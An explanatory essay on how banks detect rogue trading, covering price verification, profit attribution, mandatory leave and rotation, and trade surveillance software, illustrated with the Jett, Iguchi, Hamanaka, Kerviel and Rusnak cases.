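A trader can stay within every limit and still report a profit that the bank never earned. Bonuses, promotions and higher limits depend on reported profit, so product control has to establish each day where that profit came from. Its staff value the desk's positions using prices from outside sources, break the result down by cause, and do not approve it if too much remains unexplained. Later they check that the profit has turned into cash.

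### Prices from outside the desk

A trader who holds $100 million of bonds and overstates their price by 1% adds $1 million to the day's profit. Product control should therefore take closing prices from an exchange, a data provider or several dealers, through a connection the trader can't alter. If a bond rarely trades, staff can compare the trader's price with recent sales. They should also check whether the trader's errors are mostly too high or mostly too low, because honest mistakes should go in both directions.

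Allfirst came to depend on exchange rates from John Rusnak's own computer. According to the Ludwig report, risk control staff had previously checked the rates by hand against printouts from Reuters. When an analyst set out to automate the job in 2000, Rusnak said he needed the rates to monitor his VaR and offered to supply them. After this weakness came to light, the risk assessment department cut its rating of the controls on market risk from "Good" to "Weak", but the overall rating, which was much more prominent in its report, fell only to "Acceptable".

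When the bank finally changed the source of its rates, internal auditors were reassured that Rusnak's rates matched outside ones. But he seems to have stopped falsifying them six months earlier, around the time the risk assessment staff obtained his spreadsheet. A bank that finds a compromised price source should also revalue past positions, back to the day the trader gained access.

### Explaining the day's profit

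Profit attribution divides a desk's result among its causes. Staff start with the positions held at the previous close and calculate how much they should have gained or lost from the day's market movements. They then add interest, financing costs, fees and the profit on new trades, and compare the total with the result the desk reported.

Suppose a desk starts the day with $100 million of government bonds, which gain $80,000 for every 0.01 percentage point that interest rates fall. Rates fall by 0.02 points, and the desk reports a profit of $1 million.

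| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market movement (2 × $80,000) | $160,000 |
| Interest earned, less the cost of borrowing | $5,000 |
| New trades with customers | $40,000 |
| Fees paid | −$5,000 |
| **Explained profit** | **$200,000** |
| **Reported profit** | **$1,000,000** |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **$800,000** |

If the bank's limit for the remainder is $50,000, product control should reject the $1 million and look for the trades responsible. It should treat an unexplained loss the same way, since the loss may come from a real position missing from the records. The bank also needs a limit on the running total, because a remainder of $40,000 a day would stay under the daily limit but add up to $10 million over 250 trading days.

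Profit attribution fails if staff copy the trading system's figures into the attribution categories without checking them. If the unexplained $800,000 came from a false trade and someone entered it under "new trades", the remainder would be zero. Staff should also ask why any counterparty would agree to a trade that gave the bank a large profit on the first day.

Comparing profits with cash takes longer. Over a quarter, a desk's profit should equal the net cash it received plus the change in value of what it still holds. Profits that stay in open positions and keep growing each quarter need a closer look. The check should also account for the cost of funding those positions. When Allfirst began charging for funding, its reports showed currency trading revenue rising from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, while trading income after the charge rose by only about $1.1 million.

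### A profit from exchanging equal things

Kidder Peabody, a Wall Street firm owned by General Electric (GE), reported false profits even though its closing prices were sound. Joseph Jett joined its government bond desk in July 1991, after two other firms had dismissed him, and received a bonus of only $5,000 that year. The fullest accounts of what followed are two rulings from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An administrative judge wrote the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), and the agency's commissioners decided the appeal in the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004).

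Jett traded strips, which are pieces of US Treasury bonds. A bond normally pays interest every six months and repays the principal at the end. Since 1985 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has split bonds for dealers into separate securities, one for each payment. A 30-year bond produces 60 interest strips and one principal strip. Each strip pays out only once, so it sells for less than that payment and tends to rise in price as the payment date approaches.

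A dealer can also hand in a complete set of strips and receive the whole bond, an exchange known as reconstitution. The strips and the bond are worth essentially the same, so the exchange earns nothing. The Federal Reserve completes the exchange within about a day for a small fee and does not accept instructions for a future date.

Kidder's trading system nevertheless recorded a reconstitution as a sale of strips and a purchase of a bond, and let the trader enter a future settlement date. It priced the strips as of that date, including the interest the bond would earn by then. Suppose a trader enters a reconstitution three months ahead for a $100 million bond that pays 8% a year and trades at face value. Three months' interest is $2 million. If interest rates don't change, the records would look roughly like this:

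| | On entry | Halfway | At settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sale price of the strips | $102m | $102m | $102m |
| Market value of the strips | $100m | $101m | $102m |
| Profit in Kidder's records | $2m | $1m | $0 |
| Actual gain from the exchange | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nobody had agreed to pay $102 million. In a real forward sale, the extra $2 million would compensate the seller for holding and financing the strips for three months.

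### Why the exchanges had to grow

A single entry would have done little lasting harm, because the false profit shrank to zero by settlement, but Jett kept replacing it with new entries. Suppose the trader in the example wants to report $2 million every quarter, and at the end of each quarter enters new exchanges dated three months ahead.

| Quarter | New exchanges | Immediate profit | Loss as earlier profit fades | Reported result |
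|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $2m | $0 | $2m |
| 2 | $200m | $4m | −$2m | $2m |
| 3 | $300m | $6m | −$4m | $2m |
| 4 | $400m | $8m | −$6m | $2m |

Entering another $100 million each quarter would only preserve the first $2 million of reported profit. To keep reporting new profits, the trader has to enter more each time, and even more to hide losses on real trades. If the trader stops after a year, all $8 million disappears over the next quarter.

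At first Jett could date exchanges no more than five business days ahead. An upgrade in November 1992 removed that restriction, and he entered an exchange dated 203 days ahead. The volume of new exchanges at Kidder grew from about $2 billion in December 1991 to $664 billion in March 1994.

Most of the later exchanges never took place, because a trader could cancel one with an opposite entry for the same date. From September 1993 Jett often entered a reconstitution dated about 90 days ahead, then an instruction to split the same bond dated about seven days ahead. His recorded position looked flat, but most of the profit remained. In the example, the first entry would add $2 million and the second would subtract only about $160,000. For one bond, his open reconstitutions at one point required 3.8 times as many principal strips as existed.

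| Period | Reported profit | False profit from exchanges | Actual result | Jett's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $32.5m | $40.4m | −$7.9m | $2.1m |
| 1993 | $150.7m | $198.2m | −$47.5m | $9.3m |
| July 1991 to March 1994 | $264m | $338.7m | −$74.7m | $11.4m |

Kidder named Jett its Man of the Year for 1993. In March 1994 managers ordered the open exchanges cancelled, and more than $300 million of profit vanished. Kidder fired him on 17 April. By then it had paid $8.21 million of his bonuses, including tax. GE took a pre-tax charge of $350 million, which ended a long run of rising earnings, according to The Independent.

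### Questions that missed the profit

That April, The Independent's *Phantom trading scandal will cost GE dollars 350m* reported that bond executives at other firms could hardly believe Kidder's finance staff and auditors had missed the scheme. An independent price check would not have found it, because the error was in the sale price that Kidder's own system calculated. The SEC's judge saw no sign that Jett had entered false market prices. Staff also needed to test the system's formula.

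They came close to discovering the false profits in May 1993. Charles Fiumefreddo, an accountant, noticed Jett's forward positions and told David Bernstein, an assistant to Edward Cerullo, who ran the bond division. Bernstein asked Jett how the system priced the exchanges. Jett replied, correctly, that the strips' prices added up to the bond's price plus accrued interest. Bernstein took this to mean interest accrued up to the day the trade was entered, not the settlement date, and concluded that the exchanges had no effect on profit. He relied on that conclusion until March 1994, and more than 60% of the reported profit came after June 1993.

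The trading screen showed the effect of each entry within 14 seconds, so Bernstein could have settled the question by asking Jett to enter one exchange while he watched.

Internal auditors confirmed that Kidder had a way to monitor the profit of Jett's desk, but did not check the figures. Barry Finer, the division's risk manager, asked Jett where his profits came from. Jett named three roughly equal sources: customer business, bets on differences between interest rates, and arbitrage between bonds and strips. Finer passed the answer on to Cerullo.

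Finance staff could have tested that answer with simple arithmetic. Melvin Mullin, Jett's first manager, estimated that a trader could expect to make at most 0.2% of the amount traded from strips arbitrage. To make $50 million from arbitrage, about a third of the 1993 profit, Jett would have needed to find $25 billion of bonds mispriced by that much. The SEC's expert thought the gain would rarely exceed about 0.03%, in which case Jett would have needed some $160 billion of bonds. With a proper attribution, finance staff would have found almost no such trades, and a large reported profit on exchanges for which nobody owed Kidder any money.

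Jett's 1992 results already justified such a check. His target was $1 million a month, and he reported 2.7 times that. In its original charges, the SEC said the year's profit was about double Kidder's previous best from strips. The judge's view that the results were not out of line with expectations therefore seems generous.

### The dispute over intent

Gary Lynch, a former SEC enforcement chief, led the inquiry for Kidder. According to Marray (1994), in *Another head rolls at Kidder as Jett supervisor is axed*, his August 1994 report found that Jett had knowingly manipulated the system and had acted alone. It also criticised the firm's lax oversight. Lynch's law firm interviewed Kidder employees, and GE's auditors reconstructed the trades. The reconstruction is strong evidence of what Jett entered, but Lynch's firm, which was working for Kidder, was less well placed to judge what Kidder's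 managers knew. Pare (1994), in *Jack Welch's Nightmare on Wall Street*, argued that Kidder's troubles had begun before Jett arrived and that GE could not blame them on one employee.

Jett said his superiors knew about his trading and approved it. He said Bernstein and Fiumefreddo had accepted the early recognition of profit in 1993, and that managers later told him to use forward exchanges to shrink Kidder's balance sheet. Kidder did want to report fewer assets at the end of each quarter while it sought a bank loan, and Bernstein gave Jett targets. In the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Ready to File Charges Against Jett*, Jett said documents from a shareholder lawsuit proved his managers had directed him. Lynch replied that none of the documents showed that anyone knew of the false profits before March 1994.

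After 19 days of hearings, the judge found that Jett had intended to defraud Kidder. He admitted knowing that the profits faded each day. He had also chosen bonds with an average interest rate of 10.25% for the exchanges, compared with 8.03% for customer trades, and higher rates produced larger false profits. Jett offered a computer diary in his defence, but many of the entries that helped him were missing from the copy kept at Kidder, and the judge gave them no weight. She accepted that he had told Bernstein nothing false in May 1993, but faulted him for not correcting Bernstein's misunderstanding.

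She nevertheless cleared him of securities fraud, because the exchanges were not purchases or sales of securities, and found only that he had helped Kidder break record-keeping rules. The commissioners reviewed the evidence again in 2004 and found securities fraud as well. They reasoned that Jett's false profits had concealed his losses on real trades and had led Kidder to let him trade more. GE's auditors had found that he tended to record more false profit when his real trading went worse (a correlation of −0.87). The SEC barred him from working for brokers and ordered him to repay the $8.21 million and pay a $200,000 penalty. A federal court enforced the payments three years later, according to the SEC's *Court Enforces Commission's $8.21 Million Disgorgement Order against Orlando Joseph Jett* (2007).

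Federal prosecutors did not charge Jett, and in a 1998 arbitration two of three arbitrators rejected Kidder's claims for money, while the third would have awarded it $60 million. The panel made no formal findings, so its decision is little evidence either way about his intent. In Black Enterprise's *Wall Street Rogues*, Jett complained that the judge did not understand the mathematics. He also accused Kidder and the SEC of racial discrimination, but neither the judge nor the commissioners found evidence of it. Before the commissioners ruled, the risk manager Eric Falkenstein (2003) took a middle view in *Lessons From The Kidder-Jett Debacle of 1994*, seeing greed, apathy and incompetence more than calculated deceit.

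There is strong evidence that Jett knew the profits were false, mainly from his own admissions. He conceded that during the balance sheet programme he had entered exchanges he never meant to complete, purely to change the reported result. It is less clear whether his managers knew. Both rulings found it implausible that they would knowingly let false profits build up when discovery was inevitable, but Jett faced the same prospect and carried on. The managers also gained from his results, and Cerullo's bonus for 1993 was $15.4 million. A better reason to think they didn't know is that a single exchange could appear in the records as 62 separate entries, and no regular report gave the profit on it. Cerullo and Mullin could have missed the false profit by never asking for that figure.

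## Making traders take leave

Banks make traders spend part of each year away from their desks while somebody else runs their positions, because many frauds need regular work to stay hidden. The trader has to replace false trades before they fall due, alter statements and answer clerks' questions, and can rarely ask a colleague to do it. Joseph Jett's false profits shrank every day, so he had to keep entering new exchanges. In the earlier example, where $8 million of false profit disappears over a quarter, a trader who went away for two weeks would return to an unexplained loss of about $1.2 million.

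A stand-in can discover a fictitious trade without suspecting anything. Someone who took over the desk with the 100 index futures would try to manage the fictitious sale like any other trade, and would find that the broker had no record of it. But this works only if the stand-in does the trader's job and clerks don't save their questions for the trader's return.

### What supervisors ask for

The best-known American standard followed the trading scandals of the mid-1990s. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR letter 96-37, 1996) asks banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Fed revised it on 1 October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

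A bank should first decide which positions are sensitive. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider everyone, but to focus on people who can carry out transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and on people who can influence them. Traders who also have reconciliation or other back-office duties need particular attention.

During the absence, the bank has to cut off the employee's remote access and forbid colleagues from carrying out their instructions. Another employee must process the absent employee's daily work, and the Federal Reserve considers this the most important part. Managers may grant exceptions if they document them and tell internal audit, which should also check that people follow the policy. A small bank can rotate assignments instead of requiring leave.

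The two-week rule is not law. *Why Two Weeks?*, on the trade site BankersOnline, cites a Federal Reserve contact who said that no statute or regulation covers holidays, only the 1996 guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, also recommends two uninterrupted weeks. A bank can adopt a weaker policy, but examiners should then encourage its board to review and approve the policy and its exceptions every year, according to the examination handbook quoted in BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*.

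European bank supervisors recommended in 2010 guidelines that traders spend at least two consecutive weeks away, so that someone else would have to value their positions. India's central bank went further in 2021, telling banks to send employees in sensitive positions on leave without warning for at least 10 working days a year, and to cut their access to everything except ordinary company email. The email exception is a weakness, because a trader can use it to tell a colleague which entry to change.

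### Who picks the dates

The Federal Reserve sets two weeks as a minimum and also wants the absence to last until all pending transactions have cleared, which can take much longer. Suppose a trader relies on one false trade and has to replace it on its last day. The table shows the chance that this day falls within a two-week absence.

| Life of the false trade | Trader picks the dates | Bank picks the dates at random |
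|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 0% | 47% |
| 90 days | 0% | 16% |

A trader who knows the dates of his leave in advance can replace a false trade just before he goes. John Rusnak's false options at Allfirst usually lasted about a month, so he could have fitted a two-week holiday between renewals. If a trader had five false trades on separate 30-day schedules, a random two-week absence would cover at least one renewal about 96% of the time, but a trader who picked the dates of his leave could time all five renewals to fall outside it.

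Surprise leave is more effective than planned leave because traders can't prepare for it, but it is hard on honest employees, who may have children or have already booked a trip. A bank could let traders plan their main holiday and add a few unannounced days in which they stay at work but away from their own positions. The shorter break would miss more renewals of fake trades, but the stand-in can make up for this by asking every counterparty to confirm the open trades, whatever their settlement dates.

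The choice of stand-in also matters. Allfirst had one other currency trader, who sat next to Rusnak and reported to him from June 2001. Few people would want to question their manager's trades for two weeks and then hand them back. Someone from another desk would be more independent, but might not know the products well enough to notice anything odd.

A trader who is rotated off a desk can't expect to return and conceal problems, because the successor keeps the job. Rotation also costs the bank more than leave, since a trader may need months to learn a market and its customers, and a desk that changes hands every year may trade badly. A bank could rotate the staff who check a desk more often than its traders, which would at least stop a clerk from hearing the same explanations for years.

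### Eleven years at Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi worked for the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank. According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, he spent eight years on the paperwork for government bond trading before he became a trader in 1984. He soon lost about $200,000 and hid the loss. Over the next 11 years he took few holidays, and never more than several days at a time.

The Federal Reserve (1995) described what Iguchi did in a notice of charges that relied heavily on his written confession. Besides trading US Treasury securities, he ran the custody department, which looked after securities for the branch and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of those securities and falsified the records to show that the branch still had them. The losses reached about $1.1 billion.

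Examiners criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody, but the Federal Reserve came to believe that little had changed. Iguchi reportedly wrote that separating the two jobs in 1993 had made the losses harder to hide. Both accounts may be partly right, since the change could have made more work for him while leaving him in control.

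No control exposed him. On 13 July 1995 he confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president.

Two weeks of proper leave would probably have exposed Iguchi much earlier, because his unauthorised trading needed regular attention. Prosecutors counted about 30,000 unauthorised transactions, or roughly 11 per working day, and each one had a counterparty who expected payment or delivery. A stand-in who opened the post and took the telephone calls would have had a good chance of hearing about a trade missing from the books. The stolen bonds were easier to leave unattended, since nobody would notice the theft until an owner asked for a bond or somebody counted what was left.

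Mandatory leave would also have created a new chance to expose Iguchi every year. Even if each absence had only a 20% chance of exposing him, 11 absences would together have had about a 91% chance, provided that each stand-in checked his work independently.

Daiwa's shareholders sued its directors, and in September 2000 the Osaka District Court held several of them liable, according to *Developments in 2000 Judicial Decisions*. The main findings, translated in Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case*, show that the court rejected the shareholders' argument that the directors were negligent because the bank had no system of compulsory holidays. It instead faulted the way the branch checked its securities. Bankers Trust, another New York bank, held them, but Daiwa's inspectors went through Iguchi's own department instead of asking Bankers Trust directly, which allowed him to forge the balance.

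The court considered a direct check the most effective control and thought no combination of other methods could replace it. That seems right for the stolen securities, since one letter to Bankers Trust could have revealed the shortage on any day. But the inspectors made the same mistake for years, and a stand-in might have asked Bankers Trust simply because they didn't know the branch's habits.

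### Managers who keep the secret

Making traders take leave can expose wrongdoing only if their managers want to know about it. After Iguchi's confession, Daiwa's senior managers hid the losses from American regulators until 18 September. Time's *Booting Out the Bank* reports that on 24 July Iguchi assured his superiors there was "zero possibility" that Federal Reserve inspectors would find out if the bank bought back some of the securities. The managers had deceived examiners before. In 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' description of Iguchi's memoir in *Jailed Trader Writes Tell-All Book*, the branch disguised a dealing room as a storage area full of cardboard boxes. The regulators ended Daiwa's American business in November 1995, and the bank later pleaded guilty to 16 charges and paid a $340 million fine.

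Daiwa also owned a separate New York bank, Daiwa Trust, where traders had lost about $97 million between 1984 and 1987. The FDIC's chairman, Ricki Helfer, told a Senate committee in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995) that federal and state examiners had inspected Daiwa Trust ten times between October 1984 and January 1994. On several visits, they criticised managers for not following a two-week leave policy. Helfer thought this could have helped the misconduct begin. The leave lapses can't explain why the loss stayed hidden, because senior managers had taken part in moving it to companies in the Cayman Islands.

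Many other banks had the same weakness. *Foreign Banks* (1997), a report by the GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, reviewed examination reports on 254 American branches of foreign banks. At 22% of them, employees in sensitive positions had not taken the minimum consecutive days away, and 28% did not properly separate duties in trading or electronic payments. The GAO had selected branches with fair or poor ratings, so the figures overstate the problem for foreign banks as a whole. But they help explain why the Federal Reserve missed the danger at Daiwa. The Fed's chairman said the Daiwa branch's weaknesses had not looked extraordinary next to those elsewhere.

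### Twenty-three years in copper

Yasuo Hamanaka spent 23 years in the copper section of Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company. He joined it in 1973, became its head in 1987 and ran it until the company reassigned him on 8 May 1996. *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives the fullest account, though it identifies him only as "Sumitomo's copper trader".

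The section had lost money buying and selling copper. Hamanaka and another employee tried to recover the money by speculating in futures, and he recorded the unauthorised trades in personal notebooks instead of the company's books. From late 1993 he worked with a newly formed copper merchant in New York to push up the price. At times in late 1995 the two firms controlled all the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses.

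A two-week holiday might not have stopped Hamanaka. He had forged his superiors' signatures on documents that gave a merchant authority to trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit, so the merchant's staff could have kept the positions going while he was away. A stand-in could still have discovered the accounts by asking every broker for a full list, but only if they knew which brokers to ask.

Rotation looks more promising. If Sumitomo had limited its section heads to five years in the job, Hamanaka would have left in 1992, before the first agreement with the merchant. His successor would have needed to come from outside the section, because Hamanaka had shared the early speculation with a colleague who might have taken over the job and kept the secret.

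The events of 1996 seem to support this, though not conclusively. On 13 June, 36 days after moving Hamanaka to a new job, Sumitomo told the regulator that it had discovered large unreported losses. But the CFTC had already been investigating the company's copper trading for more than seven months, and its questions may have contributed more to the discovery than the move did (CFTC, 1996). Even if the move helped, five weeks is much longer than a normal holiday.

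Sumitomo's grip on the copper market also weakened after it announced Hamanaka's reassignment, and after his dismissal copper fell from highs of about $2,800 a tonne to under $2,000. The company put its losses at $2.6 billion. A bank should expect a similar effect when it removes any trader with a very large position. Rotation can be expensive when it comes this late, which is an argument for rotating traders before a position depends on one of them staying.

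Hamanaka admitted hiding the losses from his bosses and received an eight-year sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sumitomo to Settle 6 Copper Suits for $99 Million*. The Japanese court also blamed Sumitomo for having no effective system to control its dealers. Sumitomo maintained that Hamanaka's superiors had known nothing. The CFTC made no finding on that point and settled with Sumitomo for $150 million without an admission from the company (CFTC, 1998). If any superior did know, a new section head would have needed to report the losses to someone else.

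### Reminders without consequences

Société Générale knew that Jérôme Kerviel avoided holidays. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation, reports that the manager two levels above him formally raised it four times, in February and November 2007 and in Kerviel's annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted the explanation.

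It was a humane response, and reluctance to take leave is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 100 of a bank's traders avoid holidays and one of them is hiding a position. A manager who treated them all as suspects would be wrong about 99 of them. A rule that applies to everyone means the manager doesn't have to make this judgement. The bank disables each trader's access on a set date, and a trader who objects can explain why to someone with no stake in the desk's results.

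The first reminder of 2007 came at a good time to act, because Kerviel had only begun to build his large position in index futures in late January. The position reached €5.5 billion by the end of March and peaked at €49 billion the following January. He cancelled and replaced false trades before anyone confirmed them, so a stand-in could well have seen one reach its confirmation date while he was away. But his trading assistant entered almost 15% of the false trades, and might have continued doing so on request even if the bank had cut off Kerviel's own access.

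Rusnak did take holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was away. He also traded from home and at night. The Ludwig report found that Allfirst did not control remote access to its systems, that nobody checked what monitoring there was, and that some employees shared passwords. With a shared password, a trader on leave could log in as somebody else even if the bank had disabled his own account.

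A real absence would have caused Rusnak trouble even if his false options had a month left to run. On most days he invented late trades to keep his reported risk down. A stand-in would have had no reason to do this, so Rusnak's VaR would probably have jumped on the first evening.

### Evidence from loan officers

These cases can't show how well leave works in general, because a trader caught early by a stand-in rarely becomes famous. The best statistical evidence comes from lending. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely reassigned its loan officers, usually after about three years with the same borrower. They compared the officers' reports on borrowers as reassignment approached with their earlier reports.

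When officers expected to be moved, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The bank also came to rely more on the reports in its lending decisions. The researchers think officers disclosed more because admitting bad news hurts their careers less than having a successor discover it. A routine rule largely set the timing of moves, so the result probably doesn't come from managers moving officers they already distrusted.

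A rogue trader may not react the same way. The loan officers were softening their opinions and could correct them with little risk to themselves, but a trader who has forged documents may face prison whether or not he confesses. A fixed departure date leaves less time to win the money back, which should make confession more attractive. It could also push a trader who still won't confess into larger bets before the deadline. This is another reason to keep some of the dates secret and to watch positions closely in the weeks before a planned absence.

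Surveys of fraud cases provide weaker support. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated, and has found smaller losses and quicker detection at organisations that require leave or rotate jobs. But those organisations probably have other good controls too, and the survey includes only discovered frauds. This can exaggerate the benefit of leave. If stand-ins uncover many small thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, those cases lower the survey's typical loss even if the largest frauds continue as before.

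## Monitoring trades and behaviour with software

A stand-in sees a trader's work for perhaps two weeks a year, but software can check every trade every day and send anything odd to someone for explanation. Banks call these recorded anomalies alerts. An alert is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud, because honest traders also cancel trades, work late and make mistakes.

### What to look for

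False trades need upkeep, and each change leaves an entry in the bank's systems.

| Sign | How it could point to concealment | Common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or amended trades | The trader removes or alters a false trade before anyone confirms it | A typing mistake, or a customer who changes an order |
| Late trades | The trader waits to see whether a real trade makes money before recording it | A busy day or a system fault |
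| Off-market prices | A false price creates a profit or hides a loss | An unusually large deal |
| Deferred settlement | Nobody outside the bank expects cash for weeks | The customer asked for a later date |
| Internal counterparties | No outsider can deny the trade | Desks regularly pass risk to one another |
| Unusual hours or access | The trader changes records when colleagues have left, or uses someone else's login | Foreign markets, or cover for a colleague |
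| Messages | The trader asks a clerk to hold back a question | An ordinary request or a joke |

A trader at the Australian bank Westpac made more than 100 fictitious entries, according to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Bans Jeremy Kaviraj Nambiar for 8 Years*. Some used off-market prices to create a false profit, and others hid a loss of $1 million.

Unusual working hours are a weaker sign of rogue trading. The Macquarie trader whose false trades went unnoticed for 20 months was working from home during the pandemic and helping colleagues in other time zones, according to the legal publisher i-law. He would have had a good excuse for logging in at night.

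A single amended trade is little reason for suspicion. But if a trader postpones the settlement of the same trade five times, always just before the counterparty would have to confirm it, an honest explanation is much harder to find.

### Market abuse and concealment

Much of the monitoring software in banks looks for market abuse, such as insider dealing and market manipulation, rather than rogue trading. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, market abuse harms other investors. The software monitors clients as well as the bank's own traders. In related research, *Needles in a haystack* (2025) searches for company insiders who trade at suspiciously similar times, after allowing for innocent causes such as the fixed periods when insiders may trade.

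A fictitious trade never reaches a market, so market data alone won't show it. Macquarie's false trades, for example, had no effect on prices. The real position paired with a false hedge may also look normal to an exchange. A bank can therefore spend heavily on market abuse surveillance and still have little protection against a rogue trader. To find concealment, the software needs to compare the bank's internal records, including earlier versions of each trade, with outside records.

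### From fixed rules to language models

Banks usually monitor trades with fixed rules, as Neyret, Ouaggag and Allain explain in *Trading Desk Behavior Modeling via LSTM for Rogue Trading Fraud Detection* (2020). For example, a rule may raise an alert when a trade exceeds a certain amount. Rules are easy to explain and test, but banks mostly base them on past frauds, so a new scheme may not match any of them. The rules also produce many false alerts.

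A trader who learns a monitoring rule can avoid triggering it. At Macquarie, product control asked for an explanation of backdated trades only if together they changed the profit by more than $50,000. The team told the trader about this threshold, and he entered offsetting false trades to keep the change in his desk's profit below it.

Statistical methods compare a trader's behaviour with what is normal for that trader or desk. If someone usually amends 10 trades a day, with a standard deviation of 3, then 25 amendments in a day is five standard deviations above average. These methods require no examples of fraud, but the unusual behaviour they find is often harmless. *A Clustering-Based Framework for Identifying Suspicious Trading Patterns in Capital Market* (2026) marked 2.02% of more than a million trades on the Dhaka Stock Exchange as suspicious, which is over 20,000 trades. The researchers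 had no confirmed cases to check these against. They judged the software mainly by how cleanly it sorted the trades into groups, which doesn't show whether anyone did anything wrong.

Machine-learning models find patterns in past data. A bank can train one on known frauds, or train it to predict ordinary behaviour and raise an alert when actual behaviour differs greatly from the prediction.

Older tools searched messages for suspicious words, but a language model can take account of context. For example, "Please leave this until tomorrow" is an ordinary request unless it concerns a trade that no counterparty has confirmed. A bank could also use a language model to compare a trader's explanations with the trade records.

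Such a tool can only check what people write down. The Macquarie trader sometimes settled the day's profit figure privately with someone in product control, and they then agreed to send a "clean email" to the wider team. Software that checked only the team's mailing list would have found nothing wrong.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 10,000 traders, 2 of whom are hiding positions. A tool flags 90% of traders who hide positions and 1% of honest traders. On average, it will flag 1.8 traders who are hiding positions and about 100 who are honest. Although the tool sounds very accurate, fewer than 2% of the people it flags are hiding anything.

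A manager who checks 50 of these alerts has roughly a 30% chance of finding no concealer, and may well conclude that the tool doesn't work. But if each alert takes a day to check, 100 false alarms take about half a year of one person's time, a small expense compared with a loss in the billions. The work becomes unmanageable if the bank runs the tool every day and gets 100 new false alarms each time, or about 25,000 a year.

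A bank can reduce the number of alerts people review by sending them only those with a high risk score. Merrill Lynch used such a threshold in its monitoring for money laundering. In September 2026 the SEC fined it $7.5 million because the threshold had kept potentially suspicious activity from human investigators, according to International Business Times UK's *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (2026). A bank that sets a threshold should therefore have someone check a random sample of the alerts below it.

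### Combining signals

A better way to reduce false alarms is to look for traders who show several signs at once. For example, the bank could add a second tool with the same accuracy and look for traders whom both tools flag.

| When the bank investigates | Concealers caught (of 2) | Honest traders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One tool raises an alert | 1.8 | 100 |
| Both raise an alert, and their errors are independent | 1.62 | 1 |
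| Both raise an alert, but half of one tool's false alarms also appear in the other | 1.62 | 50 |
| Either raises an alert, and their errors are independent | 1.98 | 199 |

The second row shows a large improvement because each alert is 90 times as likely for a concealer as for an honest trader (90% against 1%). The odds that a trader is a concealer start at about 1 to 5,000. One alert raises them to about 1 to 56, and a second, independent alert raises them to 1.6 to 1.

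The third row is probably closer to what happens when both tools use the same trade records, because a desk whose customers often change their minds will have many amendments and cancellations. Once a trader has one alert, a second is less than twice as likely for a concealer as for an honest trader (90% against 50%), so it raises the odds of concealment to only about 1 to 31. Signals from separate sources, such as trade amendments and the clearing house's margin demands, are more likely to be independent.

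Different monitoring tools may also miss the same traders. If a trader can keep a false trade out of the data altogether, adding more tools that use those data won't help detect it.

Software can allow for correlation between signals. Neyret and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of figures is, given how the figures normally move together. For two signals it is:

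D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the two signals, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose amendments and cancellations are both 3 standard deviations above average. If the two are unrelated, D is about 4.2. If their correlation is 0.9, D is only 3.1, because the high number of cancellations adds almost no information. But if amendments are at 3 while cancellations are at their average, the same correlation gives a D of 6.9, because one rarely rises without the other. The formula corrects the score for the correlation, but the bank still lacks independent evidence.

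### Tests against known cases

Neyret and colleagues, one of whom worked in Société Générale's audit department, tested a machine-learning model on a real desk that traded mostly in Latin American currencies. For each hour, the model predicted the share of trades that the desk would amend, the average number of changes to those trades, and the share it would cancel. It used data from the previous 48 hours and two measures of market conditions. A large prediction error raised an alert.

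The team trained and tested the predictions on four and a half years of records that they believed contained no rogue trading. They then tried the detector on two other months containing 42 trades known to be abnormal, each in a different hour. It flagged 59 of more than 1,400 hours and caught 5 of the 42 trades, while flagging 59 hours at random would have caught about 2. An earlier version flagged 73 hours and caught 16 of the trades, but the team dropped it because one of its inputs added up trade sizes that were not comparable across products.

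The researchers thought the five hits would probably have alerted analysts to the pattern. This is plausible because an investigator needs only one good lead, but the result comes from a single desk, and nobody had yet checked the other alerts. The method also needs clean training data. Jérôme Kerviel hid his trades for about two and a half years, so a model trained on his desk's records from that time could have learned to treat false hedges as normal.

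Case studies also provide warning signs. *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2017) analyses Nick Leeson, Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli using control balance theory, which links misconduct to the balance between the control people have over others and the control others have over them. Rafeld's dissertation, *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading* (2018), compares the traders' methods and the early warnings, using published investigations, research and news reports.

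These studies can help a bank decide what to monitor, but they include no honest traders for comparison, so they can't be used to measure how accurate a tool would be. A model fitted to only three cases, those of Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli, could also treat a background in support jobs as a warning sign, because all three men had one. It would then flag many honest former clerks, and that feature wouldn't help it detect Joseph Jett, who came to Kidder Peabody from other trading firms.

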